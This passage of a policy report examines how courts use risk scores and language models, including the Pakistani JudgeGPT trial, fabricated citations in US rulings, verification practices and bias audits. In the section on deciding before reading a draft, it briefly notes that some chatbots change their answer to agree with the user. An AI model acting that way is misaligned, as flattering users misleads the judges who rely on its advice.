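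Age explains much of this. The man arrested for burglary scores higher on the PSA because he is only 22. At sentencing, many judges would be more lenient because of his age, since they consider young people less blameworthy. After Virginia courts began using the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points relative to older defendants'. It would have risen by 15 points if courts had followed every recommendation.

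Leniency towards the young is a legitimate aim of sentencing, so these overrides were not necessarily mistakes. Judges' overrides also differed by race, which has no such justification. The gap between Black and white defendants' sentences widened in courts where the score had the most influence, partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a similar finding by a researcher named Ho. When a tool recommended probation for low-risk people, judges rejected the advice more often for Black defendants, whose jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white defendants.

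### The few judges whose overrides beat the score

Overrides can be tested more clearly in bail hearings where judges may consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied such hearings in a large mid-Atlantic city. To separate a judge's skill from strictness, they compared the judge's results with those of releasing the same number of defendants by lowest risk score. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, for example, the comparison was with releasing the 80 who had the lowest scores. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, which helped the researchers estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

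On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were fairer. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered 62 judges, so the successful group was only about six people, and any explanation of what set them apart is tentative.

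The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants whose recorded characteristics were similar, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The better judges were less likely to release someone if a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and more often ordered treatment or counselling.

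The weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also jailed more people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address predicted little. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable benefit. The two groups did not differ in years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

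These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the recommendation. Thresholds may explain the difference, as with the New York study. Angelova and colleagues tested only each judge's choice of which defendants to release, whereas in Dane County the recommendation was also stricter than the judge. A judge may be poor at ranking defendants by risk and still be right to reject a threshold that is too strict.

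### Do judges obey the score, and do they improve?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Laboratory studies have found that risk scores influence people's predictions only modestly. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their prediction in 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In another, Green and Chen found that people with advice predicted better than people without it but worse than the algorithm alone.

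An experiment with judges suggests a subtler danger, that a judge can resist a tool in general and still apply it selectively. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) tested whether the effect of risk information depends on a defendant's social class in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*. According to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, the information made judges' sentences harsher for relatively poor defendants but not for affluent ones.

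The court studies also give little reason to fear that judges will simply obey the recommendations. The Dane County judge rejected a quarter of the recommendations on the printouts, and Virginia's courts rejected more than half of the recommendations for alternatives to jail or prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think such results should calm fears of automation bias. Their view is reasonable for the average case, but the studies did not examine whether judges checked the facts behind the scores they accepted. A judge who rejects many recommendations could still miss an error in a criminal record.

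Workplace pressure may matter more than the tool. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines US immigration officers, who use a risk tool to help decide whether to detain people. After the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, officers rejected its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before. Their supervisors then overruled more of the officers' decisions to release people. Judges usually have more independence than these officers, unless their superiors monitor their overrides of the tool.

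Viljoen and colleagues' meta-analysis of 22 studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, gives some support to the hope that risk scores will improve decisions. Places that used risk tools had less incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85). At these ratios, a court that would otherwise jail 40% of defendants would jail about 30%, and a reoffending rate that would otherwise be 25% would be about 22%.

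Those would be worthwhile gains, but Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall evidence as low quality because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A county that adopts a risk tool may also change its bail law or hire more pretrial staff in the same year, and a before-and-after comparison may not separate the tool's effects from the effects of those changes. The Dane County trial is much less open to this problem, and it found no improvement. But it tested only one tool in one county, and a better tool might do more. A court should not expect a score to reduce mistakes until a trial of its own shows that it does.

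### Four choices about how to present a score

A court that uses a risk score must also decide when to show it, whether to attach a recommendation, whether judges should record their own view first, and whether they must explain overrides. The evidence is strongest on recommendations.

Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated in which cases showing the PSA would help. The best rule they found was to show it only for people with fairly high scores for both missed hearings and new arrests, and a violence flag. This would prevent about one mistake per 100 cases. That is too few to base a policy on, but it suggests that a court loses little by not showing the score in low-risk cases. No study described here tested when in a hearing it is best to show the score. Virginia's experience shows that lawyers may act on a score before the judge does, so the defence needs it as early as the prosecution does.

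Adding a recommendation can change decisions even if the prediction stays the same. Judges in Kentucky saw risk scores alone until June 2011, when they also began receiving recommendations, but only for people below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. If judges had been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases, they would be lenient in 65 to 70 with the recommendation.

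Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a released person commits a crime. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders fits this explanation. Although the tool could only justify longer sentences, sentences fell overall, perhaps because a low score made leniency safer for the judge. The wish to avoid blame can also favour detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

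A court should therefore treat a recommendation as a policy it has chosen, and omit the recommendation if it only wants to inform judges. If the court wants to release more low-risk people, recommending leniency is a promising way to do so. Recommendations stricter than current practice, such as Dane County's, need much better evidence.

Quebec's guidelines for language models advise judges to form their own analysis before opening the tool, and a court could apply the same idea to risk scores. None of the court studies tested it. The main advantage is that the court could compare the judge's first view with the final decision and see how often the score made a difference. But judges may become attached to their first view and ignore good advice. The 7% in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment may be a sign of this, since those participants had already made a prediction. To try the idea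 in half of its cases, a court would only need the judge to write "release" or "detain" before seeing the score.

The evidence on whether requiring reasons makes judges override less is indirect. Virginia judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, and they stay within them about 80% of the time. But when the risk assessment form recommended an alternative to jail, an ordinary jail sentence still counted as within the guidelines, so judges could reject the recommendation without explanation, and they often did. Other differences between the two decisions could explain why judges followed the guidelines more often. Still, having to give reasons probably discourages overrides. That would help in the many cases where judges override badly, but do harm in the few where they know something important.

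The fairest rule is to ask the judge for a short reason both when following the recommendation and when rejecting it, so that accepting it is not the easier option. The reason should name a fact about the case, which auditors can later check in the court's override log. For the man arrested for burglary, the reason could be that he missed last year's hearing because he was in hospital.

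## Using language models for research, summaries and drafts

A language model produces pages of text, which take a judge longer to read than a risk score. The judge may be right to accept almost all of it and still miss the one sentence that is wrong. Such errors have already appeared in American court orders. A large experiment in Pakistan has tested whether judges resolve more cases when they have a language model, and whether their judgments get worse.

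### One request, from question to answer

Suppose the judge in the burglary case wants to know whether a missed hearing counts against a defendant who was in hospital that day. The judge asks an assistant built like JudgeGPT, the tool in the Pakistani trial. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes how JudgeGPT works.

The judge can make the first mistake by leaving a relevant fact out of the question. For example, if a judge asks about a man who missed a hearing but forgets to mention that his sister phoned the court that morning to explain, the model's answer will be about an unexplained absence.

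JudgeGPT chooses search terms and looks for them in 128,292 judgments and 943 statutes, which the researchers split into passages of about two pages. It ranks these passages by keyword rather than by meaning, so a search for "hospital" and "missed hearing" could overlook a judgment that uses the words "illness" and "non-appearance". The judgments stop in 2024, so the tool cannot find a later ruling that changed the law.

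The language model receives only the ten highest-ranked passages, about twenty pages in all. If a passage sets out a lawyer's argument that the court rejected three pages later, the model may present the argument as the law.

The model then writes the answer under hidden instructions to cite only the cases it receives, but it also draws on its training. As a result, it could state a rule from another country and cite a real Pakistani case in the footnote.

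Finally, the judge opens the footnote. The passage is real, but the judge still has to read on to see whether the court accepted the argument, and to check an up-to-date database for later rulings.

The best-known error rate for such tools comes from a June 2025 study, cited by Satterthwaite, in which legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Developers have released much stronger models since then. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* says that stronger models have also replaced the GPT-4 family, which JudgeGPT runs on, and that current reasoning models hallucinate less. The old range is therefore a poor guide to the tools a court would buy today, though these may still hallucinate.

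A court can measure a tool's error rate by asking it questions whose answers a law librarian already knows. If the tool gets all 100 questions right, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, a judge who asks ten questions in a case has about a one-in-four chance of getting at least one wrong answer. At an error rate of 17%, the chance would be 84%.

### Invented material in court rulings

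On 30 June 2025, the chambers of Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities case called *CorMedix*. It contained made-up quotations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025). In a letter to the head of the federal courts' administration, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. Both the judge's chambers and the law school prohibited this use, and the intern had told nobody about it. A defence lawyer pointed out the mistakes on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion.

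The chambers of Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, made a similar mistake on 20 July. In a case about a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges, the court's order referred to unrelated parties, allegations and quotations. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public court records. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* adds that the two judges' orders misquoted state law and attributed fake quotes to defendants.

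Both chambers already reviewed drafts at several levels and used citation-checking software. In both cases, according to the judges, staff released an early draft that had not been through that review. AI may explain how the false material got into the drafts, but not how unreviewed drafts could go out in the judges' names. The judges do not explain this in their letters, though it is what another court would most want to know.

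Neals replaced his spoken ban on AI with a written one and strengthened the review. A written rule is clearer, but the intern had already ignored two prohibitions. Neals also acknowledges that common research tools now include AI that users can't avoid, so staff need to know which functions the ban covers.

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft before he sees it. Staff also print each cited case from the Westlaw database and attach it to the final draft. This should expose an invented case, but someone still has to compare the order with the parties' filings to catch an invented party.

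Both judges also removed the faulty rulings from public view so that nobody would rely on them. Leaving such a ruling online, marked "withdrawn" on every page, would be better because other courts could read it and learn from the mistake.

More than a year later, on 22 October 2026, a federal appeals court vacated Wingate's injunction against the state law in the Mississippi case and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that Wingate's orders had also cited a nonexistent case.

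In March 2026, La Presse reported on a Quebec Superior Court judgment for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case. The defendants have appealed and allege that the judgment cites Supreme Court of Canada cases that do not exist. According to National's *Where's the source for this?*, nobody has confirmed that AI was involved.

In April 2026, the same court annulled an arbitrator's award because he had relied on invented authorities. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) quotes the court's finding that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power". BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) notes that the invented references were central to his reasoning, and treats the ruling as guidance for judges too. If appeal courts agree, an invented case at the centre of a judgment could be evidence that the judge did not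 fully decide the case, as well as a mistake to correct.

Nobody knows how common such rulings are. Counts of fictitious citations miss those that the judge, the lawyers and the parties all fail to notice, as another article in National points out.

### The JudgeGPT trial

The results of the Pakistani trial, which Satterthwaite had mentioned while it was still running, came out in July 2026. Mehmood and colleagues built JudgeGPT with the country's Federal Judicial Academy. They enrolled 1,559 volunteer judges from 118 district courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges.

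| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT and check its answers |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

Elliott Ash, one of the researchers, taught the six lectures in each course. In the targeted course, judges practised using a language model for research, summaries and drafting. The course also warned them against asking general legal questions not tied to a particular statute or case, because the model is more likely to invent the answer.

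The researchers assigned judges to groups in more than one draw, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans. In February 2024, 979 judges signed up, and the researchers randomly chose 487 to start at once and 492 to wait until September. More judges then asked to join. In April the researchers merged 205 newcomers with the waiting judges and randomised them again, but the October version of the entry again lists the waiting group as the original 492. It also describes a separate draw for 580 later applicants, of whom 218 got the targeted course, 180 got the tool with generic training, and 182 got no tool.

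Only those 580 judges could have ended up in any of the three groups, but the main survey results compare everyone who took the targeted course with the control group. In that comparison, the share who used AI at least weekly rose by 13 percentage points from 55%. Among judges from the October draw alone, the rise was about eight points and not statistically significant.

Access to the tool without the targeted course did little to get judges to use it. After 40 weeks, judges who had taken the course had logged in nearly 60 times each and sent more than 200 prompts. Those with generic training had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. But the two groups became equally favourable towards AI, so a survey of judges' enthusiasm would have been a poor guide to how much they used the tool.

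### More cases resolved, with doubts about the size

Mehmood and colleagues' main finding is that courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. Because the national records give totals for each district but not for each judge, they compared districts by the share of their judges who had received the tool and the targeted course in March 2024. They estimate that raising that share from zero to 100% would help a district resolve 9,239 more cases a year. In the median district, where the share was 20%, that comes to 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,200.

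The same figures imply that each trained judge resolved about a third more cases (9,239 ÷ 29,200 = 32%). Those judges sent JudgeGPT about five prompts a week. A gain that large from so little use is hard to believe, even though a judge can reuse a good template many times.

Other causes could have contributed. The share of trained judges in a district depended on how many had volunteered as well as on the random draw, and courts with keen judges may already have been speeding up. Much was also changing in trial courts across the country, which closed about 5.0 million cases in 2024, up from 3.3 million in 2023. The paper's summary table also lists a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges, though a share cannot exceed 1. However, the researchers found no significant differences between the districts beforehand, and the result held when they left out one region at a time.

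The researchers had not committed to this outcome in advance. Their registry entry mentioned case disposal rates until a November 2024 update, and their plan did not list those rates as a primary outcome. They say the court records only became available later.

The trial does not estimate how JudgeGPT affected the number of cases resolved by judges who did not take the targeted course, because judges in the generic group received the tool in February 2025 and the court records end in 2024. The Decoder's claim that most of the gains disappear without training is therefore true of how much judges used the tool, but untested for how many cases they resolved.

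The researchers also estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved the courts $38.50. This estimate includes the cost of running the software but not the labour of building, maintaining and supporting it. The number of active users fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026.

### Were the judgments any better?

If judges had rushed, more people might have appealed. The average was about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, and at the median share of trained judges this rate fell by less than 1%, which may be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring, but some people with good grounds can't afford to appeal. There is also no information yet on how many appeals succeeded, and Mehmood and colleagues say it could take several years to find out.

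To measure quality, the researchers gave a GPT model pairs of judgments by the same judge, one from before the experiment and one from after it. The model rated the later judgment better 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% of the time for the control group. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it comes from only 259 judges, who had submitted the judgments themselves.

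A GPT model might favour text that another GPT model had polished. To check for this, two Pakistani lawyers each compared 90 pairs of judgments without knowing which came first. They agreed with the model 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73%). But the model and the lawyers were rating the writing and reasoning on the page, and a clear, well-argued judgment can still rest on a misread witness statement.

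According to an appendix to the paper, access to AI without training may lower the quality of judgments. The published results don't support this, because the estimate for the generic group is positive and very uncertain.

The trial also can't show whether decisions became fairer to women. The researchers had a GPT model score each judgment from 0 to 3 for language hostile to women, and found no significant change from an average of 0.26. The margin of error is wide enough that the average could have risen or fallen by more than half. More importantly, the scores measure only how judges wrote about women, so they can't show whether women with good cases won. A judge could describe a woman's evidence respectfully and still wrongly reject it.

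The chat logs record what judges asked for. In nearly 60% of prompts, they sought information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the substance and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT for the decision, the reasoning or the written ruling with little guidance beyond the facts. One asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail. Pakistan's Supreme Court has said that AI must never replace a judge's discretion, but a court that adopts such a tool should expect some judges to test that limit.

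### Why "verify everything" is not enough

The usual remedy for these risks is to check everything AI produces, as the Administrative Office of the United States Courts recommends. Satterthwaite calls verification a "myth". She argues that a full check saves no time and that judges can't check some outputs at all.

Her point about time depends on the kind of mistake the judge is checking for. Suppose a case file has 200 pages and takes five hours to read. An assistant summarises it in 30 statements, each with a link to the right page. At two minutes per statement, the judge can check them all in an hour and save four. This catches false statements but not omissions. To discover that the summary left out a letter from the employer, the judge would have to read the whole file, and the job would take six hours instead of five.

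One way to catch omissions in an AI-generated summary is to show it to both sides and ask what is missing. The lawyers know the file and have a strong incentive to notice omissions that hurt their clients. This takes the judge very little time, but it is a weak safeguard for a defendant without a lawyer, and it requires the court to disclose that it used AI.

Language models can save more time on research than on summaries, even after someone checks the citations. Reading the relevant parts of ten judgments might take two hours, compared with a day of research. A missing precedent is also easier to find than a missing fact, because an ordinary search and the parties' own arguments may reveal it.

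Other problems can't be found by reading the text. Satterthwaite notes that a judge can't inspect an algorithm to see whether flawed or discriminatory data influenced the result. A summary might use "inconsistent" for a woman's account where it would have used "incomplete" for a man's, and either word could be defensible in a single case. Only tests across many files, such as swapping a party's sex and comparing the summaries, could reveal the pattern.

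People also get tired of checking. If one citation in 50 is wrong, a clerk may check dozens without finding a problem and then begin to skim. A court should therefore limit how much AI text needs checking. A two-page note on one legal question is safer than a 20-page draft, even if both have the same error rate.

### What to check in each task

| Task | What to check | What the check may miss |
|---|---|---|
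| Citation | Find the judgment in an official database, read around the quoted passage, and see whether a later court has overruled it | A more important case that the search did not find |
| Summary | Compare each statement with its source, and read the main documents in full | A relevant fact in a document nobody read |
| Chronology | Compare each date and event with the document, and search the file for other dates | Events that the documents mention without a date |
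| Draft order | Compare names, charges, quotations and conditions with the file | Sound-looking reasons for the wrong outcome |

The judge or clerk should look up a citation independently instead of asking the chatbot whether the case is real. The same applies to citations from the parties. David Masuhara, a judge in British Columbia, asks them for the full decisions as well as the names. He told National that this helps verify the source, since anyone who has to produce the whole judgment will find out if it does not exist. In one of his cases, a lawyer who looked up 20 citations from the other side could find only one.

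A judge who uses an AI summary should decide which documents to read in full before seeing what the summary emphasizes. In a bail hearing, these might be the police account, the criminal record and anything the defence has filed.

The date on a document may differ from the date of the event it describes. Suppose a hospital letter dated 10 March describes a man's stay from 3 to 5 March. If a language model preparing a chronology lists the stay under 10 March, the stay will seem to come after the hearing he missed on 4 March, and his excuse will look false.

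A judge checking a draft order should pay particular attention to small words, since a missing "not" reverses a finding. This also applies to text that the assistant has only corrected for grammar.

Chambers need office rules too, given what went wrong in New Jersey and Mississippi. Anyone who uses AI on a draft should mark the passages it produced, so that the next reader knows which parts to check most closely. The person who checks the draft should sign a note listing what they checked. The filing system should block the release of any ruling until the judge has approved that exact version. This last rule would probably have stopped both orders, if the judges had read them before approving them.

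### Deciding before reading a draft

A well-written draft can pass these checks and still reach the wrong result. In a close case, a language model can write competent reasons for either side. Suppose the assistant drafts an order sending the man arrested for burglary to jail until trial. The judge finds all the names, dates and citations correct and signs the order, but a draft releasing the man might have passed the same checks.

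The judge should reach a view before asking for a draft, as Quebec's guidelines advise, and write it down. Two sentences are enough: "Release with check-ins. He was in hospital when he missed last year's hearing." The language model can then turn that decision into a full order. If something in the draft changes the judge's mind, the note shows the change, and the judge can record the reason.

As with risk scores, the judge may then defend that first view too stubbornly. To counter this, the judge can ask the assistant for the best objections to the decision. Asking in a new conversation, without revealing which side the judge favours, is safer because some chatbots change their answer to agree with the user.

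Training may help judges adopt this order of work. In the Pakistani trial, the targeted course appears to have led judges to ask the assistant more often to carry out decisions they had already made.

### Confidential files and unfinished thoughts

Both American judges told Congress that no one had entered sealed or private case information into the AI tools. In New Jersey, this was because the intern had no access to such information. Restricting access is a more reliable safeguard than expecting staff to remember a rule.

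A judge's questions to a language model can be as sensitive as the case file. If a judge asks how to justify refusing bail and the question leaks before the hearing, the defendant learns that the judge may have already decided. JudgeGPT sends judges' prompts to an OpenAI model hosted by Microsoft, and the researchers kept the chat histories. They removed names, case numbers and places from the examples they published, which suggests that some judges had entered details that could identify a case. The judges' consent to the study did not amount to consent from the people in their cases.

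A court should find out where the vendor stores prompts, how long it keeps them, who can read them and whether the vendor trains models on them. It should put the answers in the contract. Legal research rarely needs a name, so the judge in the burglary case can ask about "a defendant who missed a hearing while in hospital". Removing names is less effective for summaries, because the facts of a well-known crime identify the people involved. The court needs a system under its own control for summaries.

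Banning language models without providing an approved alternative may weaken confidentiality. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that by 2024 several judges were already using AI tools on their own, without court oversight. In response, the court decided to run a supervised pilot.

### Keeping the skills to check

Satterthwaite's fear that judges will lose the ability to research and reason is hard to test in a short trial. Judges with JudgeGPT and the targeted course reported spending about as many hours on legal research as the control group. But the survey took place only about three months after the course, and hours of research are a poor measure of skill.

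The risk is probably greater for law clerks than for experienced judges. A judge with 20 years' practice may sense that a quotation sounds wrong, but a new clerk who has always started from an AI answer has had less chance to develop that sense. The American clerk whose AI-written memo cited ten fake cases had already researched the question without AI, so the clerk could compare the memo with that earlier research.

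Chambers could maintain that ability by having each clerk research, say, one question in five without AI and then compare the result with the assistant's answer. This would give the clerk practice and the court a running record of what the assistant misses.

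## Auditing a tool while the court uses it

A tool that passed its tests before adoption can still go wrong once judges use it. The vendor may release a new version, clerks may start recording missed hearings differently, and judges may follow the advice for some defendants and ignore it for others. An audit during use checks for these problems in the records that the court makes at every hearing.

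### What to log

The log should let someone reconstruct what the judge saw and what the judge did with it. For the man arrested for burglary, an entry might look like this (the details are invented):

| Item | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Score formula 4.2, thresholds set on 1 March | Whether results changed after an update |
| Input | Nine factors, including one recent missed hearing | Whether the records were right |
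| Output | 5 for missing court, 5 for a new arrest, twice-monthly check-ins recommended | Whether the software followed its own formula |
| Judge's prior view | Release without check-ins | Whether the output changed the judge's mind |
| Final decision | Release with text reminders | Whether the judge overrode the tool, and in which direction |
| Reason | In hospital on the day of the missed hearing | Whether the file supports the reason |
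| Later outcome | Attended every hearing | Whether the predictions hold up |

If the tool is a language model, the court also needs to keep the judge's request, the documents supplied, the passages the software retrieved, the model's draft and the text the judge signed. Comparing the draft with the signed text shows how much the judge changed. A judge who changed nothing may have been careless or may have received a good draft, so someone has to read a sample of the unchanged drafts.

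The version matters because a fault usually affects only some releases. Poland's Ministerstwo Sprawiedliwości (Ministry of Justice) has listed faults in the software that allocates cases to judges, with the effect of each and the release that fixed it. One fault could send a case back into the draw if the case's category had since been deactivated. The ministry called the effect negligible, and the contractor fixed the fault in release 1.17. A court can find every case a fault might have affected if it has a list like this and a log that records versions.

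Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires courts to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Many appeals take longer than that, so a court should keep each entry until nobody can challenge the decision any more.

### When to check and when to stop

The court should decide in advance which audit results will lead it to suspend the tool. If it waits until a problem appears, people who have come to depend on the tool will be tempted to explain the problem away. The limits below are examples, and a court would have to choose its own.

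| Check | How often | Who | Suspend if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare 50 entries with the original records | Monthly | Court staff | More than two contain an error that changes the score |
| Look for invented cases, quotations or parties in rulings | Whenever someone reports one | A judge from another chamber | One is confirmed (suspend drafting only) |
| Compare overrides by direction and group | Every three months | An analyst outside chambers | A clear gap remains unexplained after reading the files |
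| Compare predicted and actual outcomes | Yearly | An outside auditor | The stated risks are off by more than five points, beyond the margin of error |
| Swap the party's sex in test files | Before every model update | An outside auditor | The p-value is below 0.01 |

The person who can suspend the tool should not be the person who chose it. The court also needs to be able to work without it. If clerks no longer know how to prepare a bail file by hand, the court will hesitate to suspend the tool even when it should.

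### An override log of 2,000 hearings

In a hypothetical example, a court has logged 2,000 hearings, half with white defendants and half with Black defendants. The tool's score is equally well calibrated and has the same error rates for both groups. The tool recommends supervision for 300 people in each group.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision recommended | 300 | 300 |
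| Judge ordered none (lenient override) | 120 (40%) | 60 (20%) |
| No supervision recommended | 700 | 700 |
| Judge ordered it anyway (harsh override) | 35 (5%) | 105 (15%) |
| All overrides | 155 (15.5%) | 165 (16.5%) |
| Supervised in the end | 215 (21.5%) | 345 (34.5%) |

Judges overrode the recommendation at almost the same rate for white and Black defendants, but they mostly relaxed it for white defendants and tightened it for Black defendants. An auditor who looked only at the total override rate would miss this difference. If the judges had followed the score every time, 30% of each group would have been under supervision, so an audit of the score alone would have found nothing wrong. With the overrides, the figure for Black defendants was 13 percentage points higher.

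The gaps are too large to plausibly be due to chance, but they don't prove that the judges were unfair, since the judges may have known things the score left out. The auditor can use the logged reasons to investigate this. If "has a steady job" appears in 50 of the lenient overrides for white defendants, the auditor can look for Black defendants who also had steady jobs and were supervised anyway.

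Auditors can also compare outcomes. Suppose 48 of the 120 white defendants who got a lenient override were arrested again (40%), compared with 15 of the 60 Black defendants (25%). That would suggest the judges wanted Black defendants to look safer before they would relax the recommendation. It wouldn't prove it, because averages can differ from how judges treated borderline cases, and arrests depend partly on policing.

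The auditor should then repeat the table for women and men of each race, though the figures for small groups will be uncertain. Splitting the table by judge is much less useful. If 20 judges heard 100 cases each, a typical judge saw 15 white and 15 Black defendants for whom the score recommended supervision, and made about six lenient overrides in one group and three in the other. A gap of three cases is very weak evidence about how that judge treats the two groups.

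### Swapping only the party's sex

Language models need a different test because their output is text. The auditor takes a set of closed case files, copies each one, changing only the party's sex, and gives both versions to the model. If the summaries or drafts differ systematically, sex is the likely cause.

In another invented example, an auditor tests 500 files this way. Graders who don't know which version they are reading mark an output as faulty if it leaves out a fact that helps the party, or if it casts doubt on the party's account without support in the file.

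| | Man's version sound | Man's version faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's version sound | 418 | 12 | 430 |
| Woman's version faulty | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 448 | 52 | 500 |

In 458 files, both versions got the same grade, so these files don't show which sex fares worse. In the other 42, the output was worse for the woman 30 times and for the man 12 times. If sex made no difference, the split should be close to 21 each. *McNemar's test*, a standard test for paired results, squares the difference between the two counts and divides it by the number of pairs that differ, which gives (30 − 12)² ÷ 42 ≈ 7.7. A result at least that large would occur by chance about six times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.006), so under the limit above the court would not install the model.

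The pairing makes the test more sensitive. An auditor who treated the outputs as two unrelated samples, with 70 faults for women and 52 for men, would get a p-value of about 0.08 and might conclude that nothing was wrong. The size of the effect also matters, and here women got a faulty output in 3.6 more files per 100 than men, with a margin of error of about 2.5.

Some cases are unsuitable for pairing. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, changed the patient's gender and first name but kept the symptoms, vital signs and history the same. It left 22 cases out of the comparison because the swap would have been clinically implausible, as with pregnancy. A court would have to exclude files in which pregnancy matters or the law treats the sexes differently.

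Names suggest race, age and class as well as gender, so *EQUITRIAGE* added two further comparisons. One changed the gender but kept the name, so that Keisha, a 59-year-old woman, became Keisha, a 59-year-old man. The other changed only the name, replacing Keisha with Aaliyah. If a model's output changes as often between two women's names as between a woman and a man, the auditor should not attribute the changes to gender.

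Changing genders in a court file is complicated because the file usually involves two people. If the auditor changes only the accused man in a domestic violence case into a woman, the file now describes a same-sex couple, and the model's output may change for that reason instead. Swapping both parties' genders keeps the couple mixed-sex but makes the woman the accused and the man the alleged victim. The auditor should run both versions and report the results separately.

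### Repeated runs, graders and updates

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so some of the 42 differences would have appeared even if the two versions had been identical. The auditor can estimate how many by running the woman's version of each file twice and comparing the outputs. This random variation does not favour either sex, but it can hide a real effect. Running each version five times and taking the most common grade reduces the variation. The sample size is still 500, not 2,500, because five runs on one file are not independent. *EQUITRIAGE* left repeat runs on four of its models to later work, which makes single differences in those models' answers hard to interpret.

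Five runs of two versions of 500 files produce 5,000 outputs, more than most courts can pay people to grade. A second language model could grade them, but it might have its own bias. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which used GPT-4o to grade persuasive messages written by models, tested for this by replacing words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones and having GPT-4o grade the texts again. The pattern of gender differences across 19 categories hardly changed, with correlations of about 0.99. The study also tried a different grader, Qwen2.5, and got correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments.

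Those figures are reassuring, but they are rank correlations, which show only that the categories stayed in much the same order. A grader that was slightly too harsh on women in every category would produce the same correlation. A court should also have lawyers grade a random sample of the outputs by hand.

The auditor has to repeat the whole test whenever the vendor changes the model. The vendor should not see the test files, because it could then tune the model to pass. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At a significance level of 0.05, a model that treats the sexes equally has about a 46% chance of failing at least one of 12 monthly tests. At 0.01, the chance falls to about 11%.

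### Tests on legal tasks

Researchers have begun running tests of this kind on legal tasks. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) asked leading models about a shared-parenting dispute under Czech family law. Its results are preliminary, and it concerns the advice laypeople get from chatbots, not tools for judges. Such advice still matters to courts because it can shape what people expect a judge to do. A father who reads that he has little chance of equal time with his children may settle for less, and an audit of the court's own software would not detect that effect.

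*Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments* (2025) instead examined the training material, a collection of judgments used for predicting outcomes, using a list of more than 600 terms that describe people, such as their religion, race or nationality. According to the study, the presence of such terms is not enough to make a model biased. A court could use this method to decide which swaps to try, but it would still have to test the model's output.

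Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides' arguments, and the winner changed in at least 11% of trials. An auditor can easily add the same swap to an audit. Suttle and Lillis also cite earlier findings that language models do better on American law than on the law of smaller countries. An Irish court, for example, therefore has good reason to test a tool on Irish files even if the vendor has passed a test on American ones.

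### Who should do the audit

The vendor knows the software best and can fix it, but it loses money if it reports a serious fault. The court holds the files and the log, but it chose the tool and may not want to admit a mistake. An outside body, such as a university or a public audit office, has less at stake if the vendor does not pay it and it can publish without permission, but it can do little without access to the data. Groups that represent defendants and victims know what to look for. For example, a public defender may notice that summaries keep leaving out a client's caring duties, which a statistician might not yet have thought to measure.

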